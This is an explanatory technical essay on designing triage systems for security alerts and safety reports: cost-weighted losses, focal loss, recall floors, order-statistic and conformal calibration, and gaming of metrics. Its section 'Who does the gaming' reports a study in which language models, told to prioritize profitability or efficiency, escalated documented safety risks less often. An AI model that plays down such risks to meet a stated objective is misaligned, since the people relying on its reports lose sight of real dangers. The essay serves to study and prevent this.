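# Triage objectives with asymmetric costs, recall floors and randomized review

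## How triage systems come to bury rare signals, and four designs against it

Triage means sorting items into those that a person reviews and those that the system closes without review. Organizations use it when items arrive faster than staff can read them. The standard case is security alerts, but organizations also triage accident reports, patients' messages and the documents in a lawsuit. Software now does much of the sorting, and its owners often judge it by how much reading it saves. A system can do very well by that measure while closing the few items that mattered most. Four main designs guard against this: losses that penalize misses more heavily than needless reviews, a required minimum recall, random human review of what the system closed, and metrics that score the rare or worst cases instead of the average.

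A company's security operations center watches its computers and networks for intrusions. Detection software raises an alert whenever activity matches a suspicious pattern, and somebody has to decide whether the alert matters. The software company Elastic has described how its own security team automates that decision. Fixed database queries run first. If an alert concerns an internet address that also had a low-risk employee login in the past 24 hours, the workflow closes the alert without opening a case. A language model then reviews the remaining alerts and returns a verdict and a confidence level for each. The workflow also closes any alert that the model labels a false positive with high confidence. Elastic says manual review takes 15 minutes or more per alert, which makes automation attractive. But an intruder working through an employee's hijacked laptop would probably share that employee's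 address, and the query would close the alert.

A genuine item is an alert that should reach a person because a real attack lies behind it. The suppressed pool is the set of items that the system closed or hid without human review, and a miss is a genuine item in that pool. Recall is the share of genuine items that reach a person, precision is the share of items sent to a person that are genuine, and prevalence is the share of all incoming items that are genuine. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) points out that a needless review takes time but loses no information, whereas a missed item is lost to every later stage of the process.

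Workplace safety has the same structure, but the items are less clear-cut. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) includes a fictional factory report listing 12 near misses (incidents that almost hurt someone) in one quarter. Seven happened on the third shift, which worked 20% of the hours. The plant's safety manager credits the shift's strong reporting culture, and that may be right. But 29% of the shift were new hires, with one supervisor for every 19 workers, and the cluster could equally be a warning of a serious injury to come. According to *AISA* (2026), a safety framework for highway construction sites, near-miss reports give an early view of what precedes serious incidents, though people often record them inconsistently.

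Software also sorts these reports. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has promoted Severity Scanner, which picks out incidents that employers must report by law. HSE's *Introducing a machine-learning solution to RIDDOR incident reporting* claims that the tool can assess thousands of reports in minutes with 94% accuracy. That figure doesn't show how many reportable incidents the tool misses. If fewer than 6% of the reports described reportable incidents, a tool that flagged nothing would be more than 94% accurate.

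### A worked example

Suppose a security center receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are genuine, a prevalence of 0.1%. Its analysts can review 500 alerts a day, which is the review budget. At ten minutes each, those reviews take about 83 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of ten to eleven people. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, found more alerts and a lower prevalence at one real center, which received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, with about 0.01% tied to true attacks.

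Now give the filter one point for each benign alert it closes and take one away for each miss.

| Policy | Alerts reviewed | Genuine alerts found | Accuracy | Points | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 9,980 | 0 |
| Perfect filter | 10 | 10 | 100% | 9,990 | 1.7 |
| Cautious filter, full budget | 500 | 10 | 95.1% | 9,500 | 83.3 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0 | 1,667 |

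(Accuracy here counts an alert as correct if the filter closed a benign one or forwarded a genuine one.)

Closing everything scores within ten points of perfect. It beats the cautious filter by 480 points, even though that filter catches every attack and stays within the budget. Under this scoring, forwarding a batch of alerts raises the score only if more than half of them are genuine. Only 2% of the alerts in the cautious filter's queue are genuine, so it scores poorly, although any analyst would gladly accept that precision if it meant missing nothing. When only one item in a thousand is an attack, counting both kinds of error equally is enough to produce a system that ignores attacks, even if nobody designed it to.

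Reviewing every alert is impractical at 10,000 a day because it would take more than 200 analysts. Full review does work for the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, where NASA specialists read every report within three days of its arrival, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. An unfiltered queue can also bury signals. In their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe how analysts who face constant false alarms start skimming by severity and writing blanket suppression rules. The case for filtering is therefore strong, and the dispute is over what the filter should be rewarded for.

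The percentage of noise removed is a poor measure of a triage system. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built an artificial company network with planted attacks and put a language model at the end of the detection pipeline. The model removed 90% of the false positives it received, but it also closed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Because attacks are so rare, the overall closure rate would look almost the same if the model had closed none of them. Canale therefore accounts for the review budget by scoring each pipeline on the share of attacks it finds before it exceeds a fixed number of false alarms a day. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks while raising 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% within a limit of 100.

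### Why the errors stay out of sight

A filter mostly can't learn from its misses, because its training data come from analysts' decisions, and analysts make decisions only about alerts they see. Ndichu and colleagues find that a common approach trains classifiers on analysts' past triage decisions, and *CORTEX* (2025) describes one system that imitates those decisions to close benign alerts automatically.

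*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a process that applies directly to alerts. An organization deploys a model that scores each incoming item. If the score clears a threshold, someone acts on the item and learns its true outcome; otherwise the outcome stays unknown. The naive next step is to train on the recorded outcomes alone, as though they represented all incoming items.

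Such data have selective labels, meaning that the truth is known only for items the system chose to show to a person. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017, using bail decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that defendant would have skipped trial or committed another crime, which is what a bail-prediction tool has to predict. Medicine has an older version of the problem, called "verification bias". Doctors tend to order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, which can distort estimates of a screening test's accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this bias to 1983.

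In the worked example, suppose eight of the ten daily attacks are of a familiar kind and two are of a new kind that the filter scores low. The analysts see and confirm only the eight, so recall computed from their records is 100%, while true recall is 80%. After 30 days the training data contain 240 confirmed attacks of the familiar kind and none of the new kind, so retraining biases the filter further toward the attacks it already finds. The bias is worse if the database stores "closed" as "benign", because the 60 missed attacks then train the filter to close similar alerts. Some misses surface later, through a ransom demand or an injury, but by then the harm has happened, and a quiet theft of data may never surface.

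Past verdicts can influence new ones even without retraining. Elastic's workflow gives its model the outcomes of recent related cases and flags any that ended as false positives on the same alert. This saves work when the earlier verdict was right, but a wrong verdict probably makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from reviewed items, in any quantity, cannot establish a useful upper limit on how many genuine items the system is missing. To establish one, somebody has to review items from the suppressed pool.

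### Four designs

With a cost-weighted loss, the designer picks a cost ratio, the number of needless reviews that one miss is worth, and trains the model to minimize the weighted total of the two errors. In the worked example, the cautious filter has a lower weighted total than closing everything at any ratio above 49.

A recall floor requires the system to reach a minimum recall before it may reduce anyone's workload, so saved work cannot make up for recall below the floor. *REFINE* (2026), which develops an agent that dismisses security alerts, sets the floor at 100% and maximizes accuracy subject to it. Ndichu and colleagues give a miss rate below 2% as typical of production systems. At ten genuine alerts a day, a 2% miss rate would mean one missed attack every five days.

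In random review, analysts examine closed items drawn from the suppressed pool at random with known probabilities. This lets them estimate how much the system is missing and provides some of the labels that selective labelling would otherwise leave out.

Tail-focused metrics replace the average score with one computed on the rarest, most severe or worst-handled cases. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports both an average and a rate of "severe under-triage", which is how often a system rates a patient's question at least two urgency levels too low. The rate was 0.27 to 0.31 for the conventional classifiers and zero for the four leading language-model setups, though a rate of zero in one test sample doesn't guarantee the same in a clinic.

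### Who does the gaming

Each design can fail through gaming, which here means meeting the measured terms of an objective while still losing genuine items, intentionally or not. Gaming can come from the trained model, outsiders who shape the items, or the organization that reports the figures.

A model can learn to bury rare signals without any motive to hide them. If closing everything scores 9,980 points and caution scores 9,500, training pushes the model toward closing everything. So's experiment suggests that merely stating an objective can have a similar but milder effect. Eight language models reviewed ambiguous safety documents, including the near-miss report. With no stated objective, they recommended telling the company's board in 74.4% of trials. The figure fell to 60.5% when So added a paragraph that made profitability the primary objective, even though the paragraph also warned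 against failing to surface material risks. Nothing in it told the models to play down danger, and their written reasoning acknowledged the risk more than 99% of the time. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to "maximize efficiency", which is closer to what a triage tool might get, raised the share of risk-dismissing judgments by 9.7 percentage points. However, that share barely changed for three of the eight models, and every model still escalated clear-cut dangers.

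Outsiders are a separate problem because they adapt. Ndichu and colleagues warn that attackers who understand a filter can craft working attacks that look benign to it, and they find that studies of production alert filters seldom report the common defenses. In workplace safety, a manager who attributes a cluster of near misses to good reporting habits also shapes the item that the system will sort, but may sincerely believe the explanation.

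Organizational incentives can also bury rare signals. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that when managers count tickets processed, or the time taken to close one, they push analysts to mark alerts as false positives instead of investigating them. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports that Chismon recommends measuring how quickly a security operations center (SOC) detects and responds to attacks, testing this with staged attacks, and keeping ticket counts out of outside reports. A center that followed the old metrics would game its targets even without AI, and a filter trained on its analysts' hurried verdicts would learn to dismiss alerts in the same way.

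Vendors of triage software promote measures that can look good even when their products miss attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) presents the defining goal as a state in which only validated, real threats reach analysts. A nearly empty queue doesn't show that this goal has been met, because closing every alert, including real attacks, would also empty the queue. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026) reports that the vendor advertises 99.7% agreement with human analysts over 138,475 alerts, 64% of which its product closed as false positives. The product also escalated 15% of the alerts, so it wasn't closing everything. But it disagreed with analysts on about 415 alerts, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many of those were attacks that the product had closed.

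For every design, we therefore need to know how many analyst hours it takes and how a system could satisfy it on paper while still losing genuine items. In the worked example, fifty random checks a day take 8 hours and 20 minutes, a tenth of the budget, which analysts would otherwise spend on the alerts that the filter rated most suspicious. A system can meet a recall floor of 100% by forwarding all 10,000 alerts, but reviewing them would take 1,667 hours a day. It can also meet the floor without any extra review if the organization measures recall only on alerts that analysts have already reviewed. The filter that loses two attacks every day would pass that check.

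## What theory says about cost-weighted losses

Every cost ratio implies a minimum probability at which an alert is worth reviewing. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, c_FP the cost of a needless review (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Closing the alert does harm only if it was genuine, so the expected cost of closing it is p × c_FN. Reviewing it wastes time only if it was benign, so the expected cost of reviewing it is (1 − p) × c_FP. Review is the better choice when (1 − p) × c_FP is no larger than p × c_FN. Solving for p gives the rule, which is to review the alert if

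p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With a cost ratio of r to 1, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r). The threshold is 50% when the costs are equal, 10% at a ratio of 9 to 1, and 1% at 99 to 1.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs, and showed that any sensible table of four costs reduces to a single threshold. Elkan also warned against measuring the four costs from different baselines. One widely used credit dataset came with a table that assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. The equivalent mistake in triage is to forget that reviewing a genuine alert also takes ten minutes. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, catching it saves the equivalent of only 999, because catching it takes one review, so the ratio to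 use is 999 to 1.

### What a ratio costs in analyst time

In the worked example, 10 of the day's 10,000 alerts are genuine. At 999 to 1, the threshold is 0.1%, which is also the prevalence. Suppose the filter's score carries no information, so every alert gets a probability of 0.1%. Every alert then meets the threshold, and analysts must review all 10,000, which takes about 1,667 hours a day. At this ratio, reviewing everything and closing everything give the same loss of 9,990, the first from 9,990 wasted reviews and the second from 10 missed attacks weighted at 999 each. At 100 to 1, the threshold rises to about 1%, so the filter closes every alert. The loss from closing everything is now 1,000, while the loss from reviewing everything is still 9,990.

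The table adds three informative scores. A score's quality is the chance that it ranks a random genuine alert above a random benign one. The figures assume that scores for both kinds of alert follow bell curves with equal spread, and that the filter converts scores into correct probabilities.

| Quality of the score | Reviewed at 100 to 1 | Missed at 100 to 1 | Reviewed at 999 to 1 | Missed at 999 to 1 |
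|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 76% | 26 | 9.6 | 3,089 | 3.1 |
| 92% | 162 | 5.6 | 1,593 | 1.6 |
| 98% | 124 | 2.3 | 677 | 0.7 |

At a cost ratio of 999 to 1, a better score reduces the workload, but even the best score requires 113 hours of review a day against a budget of 83. At 100 to 1, the workload at first grows as the score improves, because a weak score rarely raises an alert's estimated probability of being an attack to the 1% needed for review. The filter with 76% quality follows the cost rule correctly, yet its queue is nearly empty and it misses 96% of the attacks.

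### Three ways to apply the ratio

The simplest method is to train the model as usual and then move the threshold. The designer can instead weight the loss, counting each error on a genuine item r times, or resample the training data so that genuine items make up a larger share.

In theory the three give the same decisions. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability the model gave to the true answer. If the loss for genuine items is multiplied by r, the ideal model outputs rp / (rp + 1 − p) instead of p, which exceeds 50% exactly when p exceeds 1 / (1 + r). For resampling, *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes a method that keeps every genuine item and multiplies the number of benign ones by c_FP / c_FN. At a cost ratio of 999 to 1, that leaves 10 of the day's 9,990 benign alerts. Costs and prevalence are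 interchangeable here, so doubling the share of attacks in the training data has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss.

The equivalence depends on the model learning the true probabilities, which real models do imperfectly. Discarding 99.9% of the benign alerts removes most of what the model could learn about harmless activity, and duplicating the attacks can lead it to memorize them. Elkan argued that changing the balance of the data has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

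In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found support for that advice in neural networks. They compared chest X-ray models trained with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 with models trained without weights, whose predictions they adjusted for the costs afterwards. The adjusted models had about 7% lower loss on the weighted objective, and the worst of their five runs beat the best of the five weighted runs. Diagnoses improved less, by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two of the other three conditions tested. Ignoring the costs altogether did worse than either method.

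Their explanation is that heavy weights reduce the incentive to learn. At 99 to 1, the ideal output for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 92%, and for one with a 50% chance it is 99%, so training gains little from telling the two apart. It's less clear that this applies to alerts. Between 0.1% and 1%, where many alerts would fall, the ideal output rises from 9% to 50%, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. But pneumonia made up only 0.3% of their training labels, and adjusting for costs after training still worked better than weighting. In deep networks, loss weights can also lose their effect as training continues.

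Combining the methods by accident applies the ratio twice. If a vendor trains a filter with weights of 100 to 1 and the customer then sets the threshold at 1/101, the effective ratio is 10,000 to 1. The customer can recover the probability from a weighted output s by computing s / (s + r(1 − s)), but needs to know the vendor's weight ratio r.

*Balancing the Scales* (2025) proves that, for any unequal pair of costs, a weighted loss no longer minimizes the total number of errors. This is intended in triage, where one kind of error matters more than the other.

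### Focal loss

Focal loss looks like a cost-weighted loss but emphasizes something else. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for software that finds objects in images, where the model checks around 100,000 locations per image and nearly all are background. If p_t is the probability that the model gives to the true answer, the loss is

FL(p_t) = −(1 − p_t)^γ × log(p_t)

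With γ = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, which worked best in the paper's experiments, an example that the model gets right with 90% confidence contributes a hundredth of its cross-entropy loss, while one with p_t below 50% keeps more than a quarter.

The loss therefore emphasizes hard examples, which are not necessarily costly ones. An attack that the model confidently classifies as benign keeps almost its full loss, which is useful, but so does a harmless alert that the model confidently classifies as an attack. A devastating attack that the model already recognizes adds very little to the loss. In practice, Lin and colleagues added a separate weight for each class, and a cost ratio would enter through those weights.

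Focal loss also distorts the scores. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that a model that minimizes it still picks the most probable class, but that its scores are generally not true probabilities. With two classes, they lie too close to 50%. For an alert with a true probability of 0.1%, the ideal model with γ = 2 outputs about 7%. An analyst who treated that score as a probability and applied the 1% threshold would review everything.

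Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived an exact correction, which divides each class's score v by (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v and then rescales the results to add up to 1. It works only if training has found the minimum of the loss. In their image tests, it improved the probabilities on a large dataset but made them worse for a deep network on a smaller one. It may well also make them worse for a filter trained on a few hundred confirmed attacks. A center that reviews the 500 highest-scoring alerts every day doesn't need the correction, because with two classes the distortion leaves the order of the alerts unchanged.

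### How genuine items still get lost

With any finite cost ratio, enough saved reviews can outweigh a miss. At 100 to 1, the cautious filter from the worked example reviews 500 alerts, finds all 10 attacks and has a total cost of 490. Suppose a stricter filter reviews 300 alerts and finds 9 attacks. Its total cost is 391, from 291 needless reviews plus 100 for the miss. The stricter filter therefore scores better, saving 33 hours of review a day but missing one attack a day. Each miss carries the same penalty, so the 300th of the year adds as much to the total as the first.

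*REFINE* searches for the best written instructions for an alert-closing agent. Each candidate earns three points for closing a benign alert, one for escalating a genuine one, minus one for a miss and zero for a false alarm left in the queue. Under this scoring, closing an alert earns more on average than escalating it whenever the chance of an attack is below 60%. In one run on credential-theft alerts, the top-scoring candidate earned 267 points despite missing one of eight threats, and only a separate recall requirement kept it from winning. The best candidate that caught all eight earned 257.

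The developers also argue that no penalty weight could replace that requirement. Because one edit to the instructions can drop recall from 100% to 75%, they say a light penalty permits misses and a heavy one makes escalating everything the best option. They are right about light penalties, but their own figures don't support the claim about heavy ones. The objective they criticize is accuracy minus λ times the shortfall in recall, and the shortfall is zero for any candidate that catches every threat. In the run above, every λ over 0.24 would have selected the same candidate as the recall requirement. Heavy weights do flood the queue when a score can't separate attacks from noise, as in the table. A recall floor also usually has an equivalent cost ratio (its multiplier, in optimization terms), but the designer doesn't know that ratio in advance.

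A single weight for all genuine items also favours the common kinds. Suppose the two new attacks in the earlier example are among 2,000 similar-looking alerts, each with a 0.1% chance of being genuine. If a missed attack counts 100 times as much as an unnecessary review, closing the whole group adds 200 to the loss and reviewing it adds 1,998, so the filter closes it every day. The eight familiar attacks take fewer unnecessary reviews to find, so minimising the loss means finding those and missing the new ones. The single weight doesn't account for the possibility that the two missed attacks are the most dangerous.

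The rule also depends on very small probabilities. If a type of alert is genuine 0.12% of the time and the filter estimates 0.08%, the rule closes every alert of that type at a cost ratio of 999 to 1. The gap is four attacks in 10,000 alerts, and chance alone can easily shift the number of attacks in a sample of that size by three or four. Some models make much larger errors. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature of an item as independent evidence, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 even when they rank items correctly.

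### Choosing the ratio

The cost ratio sets the threshold, so whoever picks the ratio largely decides what gets missed, and developers mostly pick it by judgment. *SA-DRL* (2026), a ransomware detector that learns from rewards and penalties, penalizes a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, "without claiming a precise empirical cost ratio". This weighting cut the miss rate by 43% and raised the false-positive rate by 0.20 percentage points, which would mean about 20 extra reviews a day in the worked example. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate security incidents, includes the relative cost in its scoring formula as a parameter, which its developers set at 3.

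Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, assumed a representative cost ratio of 10 to 1. On a standard set of network traffic, they recalibrated one model's probabilities and lowered its threshold from 50% to 9.1%. Its misses fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. This is an excellent trade, but the dataset contains tens of thousands of attacks. Where one alert in a thousand is genuine, an alert reaches 9.1% only if its evidence is about 100 times as common among attacks as among benign alerts. In the worked example, the cautious filter also beats closing everything only when the ratio exceeds 49 to 1, well above the 10 to 1 assumed here.

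When the costs are unknown, a common default is to set the cost ratio to the number of benign items per genuine attack. Ling and Sheng describe this default, as do Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) in *Imbalanced classification*. In the worked example it gives 999 to 1, the break-even point. But this ratio reflects how rare attacks are rather than how harmful they are, so if attacks became twice as common, the default would roughly halve the weight on missing one.

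Estimating the cost of a miss is hard too. If a review takes ten minutes, a ratio of 100 to 1 equates a missed attack with less than 17 hours of analyst time, and 999 to 1 equates it with about 167 hours, roughly one analyst's month. A serious intrusion can cost far more. If a miss cost as much as 100,000 reviews, the threshold would be 0.001%, and nearly every alert would probably clear it. But not every missed alert ends in disaster, because an analyst may see a later alert from the same intrusion. The cost of a miss is therefore the damage multiplied by the chance that nothing else catches the attack in time, and few organizations are likely to have a good estimate of that chance. Feng and colleagues add that putting a number on such costs can be immoral as well as difficult. In workplace safety, for example, someone would have to decide how many saved reviews would offset one injury.

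The staffing budget may set the ratio without anyone discussing it. A center that can review 500 alerts a day, with the 98% score from the table, behaves as if a miss were worth about 630 needless reviews. With the 92% score, the same 500 reviews imply a ratio of about 270. Switching to the worse filter while keeping the same staff therefore more than halves the implied value of catching an attack.

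### Costs per item and recalibration

One way to address the single-weight problem is to give each item its own cost. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 15.5%, and a $10,000 payment if it is at least 2.1%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) applies the same idea to any set of records, with a separate threshold for each record.

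A security center could likewise use a cost ratio of 5,000 to 1 for alerts on the server that stores passwords and 50 to 1 for alerts on a test laptop. This is better than using one ratio for everything. However, a bank knows the size of a payment before it decides, while an analyst often has to investigate an alert to learn how serious it is. An intruder can also start on the test laptop and move to the server later. Severity weights can also be less reliable in safety reporting, where the person who grades a near miss may be the manager responsible for it. Even with per-item costs, a system can still offset a miss by avoiding enough false alarms, and the weights only change how many it must avoid.

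Recalibration corrects errors in the probabilities. The designer compares predictions with outcomes and adjusts the scores until alerts rated at 1% are genuine 1% of the time. If only the prevalence has changed, Elkan's formula makes the adjustment without new labels by multiplying the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the new odds of a genuine item to the old odds. A filter trained where 1% of alerts were genuine might give an alert a probability of 10%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the corrected figure is about 1.1%, just enough to justify review at a cost ratio of 100 to 1. The formula assumes that attacks still look the way they did in training, an assumption that a new kind of attack violates.

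Ling and Sheng describe a method that avoids probabilities by trying many thresholds on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest misclassification cost. It needs only a correct ranking of cases. But selective labels distort the search. If analysts have confirmed only the eight familiar attacks, the search will settle on a threshold that catches those eight at the lowest cost.

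## What theory says about recall floors

A recall floor is a minimum recall that a filter must meet, no matter how many reviews a lower recall would save. The designer picks a maximum miss rate α, such as 5%, and looks for the filter that sends the fewest benign alerts to analysts while keeping recall at 1 − α or higher.

Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved the same problem for hypothesis tests in 1933. The best filter computes a likelihood ratio for each alert, which is how common its features are among genuine alerts divided by how common they are among benign ones. It forwards every alert whose ratio exceeds a constant, and the designer sets that constant as high as the floor allows. A higher likelihood ratio also means a higher probability that the alert is genuine, so the filter still applies a threshold on probability,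 as it does with a cost ratio, but the designer chooses the threshold to meet the floor instead of calculating it from the costs.

### The cost ratio inside a floor

A Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimizing under a constraint, turns the floor into a price. The designer minimizes

share of benign alerts reviewed + λ × (miss rate − α)

and raises the multiplier λ until the miss rate falls to α. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, show that for any given λ this is an ordinary cost-weighted problem. They divide each class's weight by that class's share of the items, which for triage gives a cost ratio of

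r = λ × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

The worked example has 10 genuine alerts among 10,000, so r is 999λ. The table uses the same bell-curve scores as before and rounds to the nearest ten, except in the first row.

| Quality of the score | Reviewed at a 90% floor | Reviewed at a 95% floor | Reviewed at a 99% floor | Cost ratio implied by the 95% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 9,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 999 |
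| 76% | 6,110 | 7,410 | 9,080 | 3,140 |
| 92% | 2,370 | 3,620 | 6,280 | 3,630 |
| 98% | 440 | 890 | 2,510 | 1,540 |

Even with the best score, a 95% recall floor requires 148 hours of review a day, and the budget is 83. Raising the floor to 99% adds 270 hours a day and catches 0.4 more attacks a day, or about 4,000 reviews for each extra attack. That budget of 500 reviews would support a floor of about 91% with the best score, but only 64% with the 92% score.

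A recall floor and a fixed cost ratio also respond differently when attacks become rarer. Recall depends only on genuine alerts, so if attacks still look the same, the threshold for 95% recall doesn't change and the implied cost ratio rises. At the 0.01% prevalence that Yang and colleagues found, the ratio in the last row would be about 15,400 to 1. The center would then be doing ten times as many reviews for each attack, probably without anyone having decided to.

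The objective must include workload because reviewing every alert gives 100% recall and meets any floor. Reviewing a random 95% of alerts meets a 95% floor on average, without any ability to detect attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which evaluates language-model agents on security alerts, therefore reports recall together with "investigation load", the share of alerts that reach an analyst.

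The designer can instead fix the workload and maximize recall. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) does roughly this, comparing three triage methods on 74,909 real alerts under a limit on benign escalations. With a single score, a workload cap and a recall floor lead to the same set of possible thresholds. They differ when the score gets worse and the designer resets the threshold. A recall floor then makes the queue grow, which analysts will notice, while a workload cap keeps the queue the same length and lets recall fall unnoticed.

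### Setting the threshold with the order-statistic method

So far we have assumed that the designer knows exactly which threshold gives 95% recall. In practice, the designer has to estimate it from a calibration set, which is a set of labelled items held back from training. The obvious method is to pick the highest threshold at which 95% of the genuine items in that set would still reach an analyst. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried the equivalent on 1,000 simulated datasets. Only about half of the resulting classifiers kept the true error below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the estimate over five splits of the data, did no better. Recall in a sample is about as likely to be above the true recall as below it, so a threshold that only just reaches 95% in the sample will fall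 short in use about half the time.

Their solution uses order statistics, which are simply the sample's scores in sorted order. For triage it works like this:

1. Hold back n genuine items and train the model on the rest of the data.
2. Score the n items and sort them from least to most suspicious.
3. For each position j in that list, consider closing every alert that scores below the j-th item. The probability that the true miss rate exceeds α is then at most the chance of getting j − 1 or fewer successes in n trials that each succeed with probability α.
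4. Use the largest j for which that probability is at most δ, the risk of failure that the designer will tolerate.

The case j = 1, where the threshold is the lowest score in the calibration set, shows why this works. If the calibration set includes even one of the 5% of genuine alerts that the model scores lowest, the threshold is low enough to keep the true miss rate at or below 5%. The floor fails only if all n items came from the other 95%, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power n. That probability is 5.1% for 58 items and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the smallest calibration set that supports a 95% floor with 95% confidence. In general, n must be at least log δ / log(1 − α).

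The method assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores or the quality of the model. A bad model still meets the floor, but with a longer queue.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels and gives a weaker guarantee. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, set out the general rule, which applies to any bounded loss. For a recall floor, the loss is 1 for a genuine item that the filter closes and 0 for one that it forwards. The designer starts with a threshold low enough to forward everything and raises it for as long as

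(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of genuine items in the calibration set and m is the number of them that the filter would close. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next genuine alert as a miss in advance. If that alert comes from the same population as the calibration items, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of falling below the threshold is therefore at most (m + 1) / (n + 1). Even with no misses in the calibration set, 1 / (n + 1) must not exceed α, which sets the minimum sample.

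| Recall floor | Genuine items needed for 95% confidence (order statistics) | Genuine items needed for an average guarantee (conformal) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 9 |
| 95% | 59 | 19 |
| 99% | 299 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 999 |

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes how the true miss rate varies across these sets. The rate follows a beta distribution, and the guarantee controls only its mean. With 19 items and a 5% limit, the average miss rate is 5%, but 38% of possible calibration sets give a filter that misses more than 5% of genuine alerts, and 14% give one that misses more than 10%. The spread shrinks as the set grows. With 999 items and the same limit, the true miss rate would usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

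A security center has one filter and one calibration set, so a guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibration sets gives little assurance about that filter. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection in engineering, where calibration data are often scarce, and proposes a guarantee for the single predictor in use. For rare attacks, the order-statistic method is the better choice, provided the center can find enough labels.

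The conformal guarantee also assumes that lowering the threshold never turns a caught item into a miss. This is true of one score with one threshold, but it can fail when the designer compares many filters, such as a hundred versions of an agent's instructions, and keeps the first acceptable one. With 100 candidates and 1,000 calibration items, Aldirawi and colleagues can guarantee only that the average miss rate is at most 5.6 percentage points above its limit. That excess is larger than the entire 5% miss rate that a 95% recall floor allows. With 10,000 items, the bound on the excess falls to 1.8 points.

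### What the labels cost

A kind of warning that appears once a month would take almost five years to supply 59 examples and about 25 years to supply 299. The winning *REFINE* candidate caught all eight threats, but that result would support a recall floor of only 69% with 95% confidence, even if the developers hadn't used those eight threats to choose it.

The examples also have to be independent. If one intrusion sets off 40 alerts, they probably resemble each other, and 59 alerts from three intrusions carry much less information than 59 separate attacks. Training requires genuine items too. Tong and colleagues hold back half of theirs for calibration, so a calibration set of 59 requires 118 in total. In their own data for predicting state-led mass killings, only 60 of 6,365 observations came before a mass killing, which leaves 30 for calibration, fewer than the 59 needed. They suggest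 that a miss rate of up to 20%, with 90% confidence, might be a reasonable limit for political scientists who can accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

Medical datasets can be just as small. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a widely used set of 181 lung cancer patients, of whom 31 have the rarer of two cancers. A 95% floor for that cancer would need 59 patients who have it, almost twice the number available, even with none set aside for training. They avoid this minimum by assuming that both groups' measurements follow bell curves of the same shape, so that the threshold can be set from estimated means and spreads. The floor then depends on the assumed shape of the lower tail, where the least typical attacks would be, and a new kind of attack could easily break that assumption.

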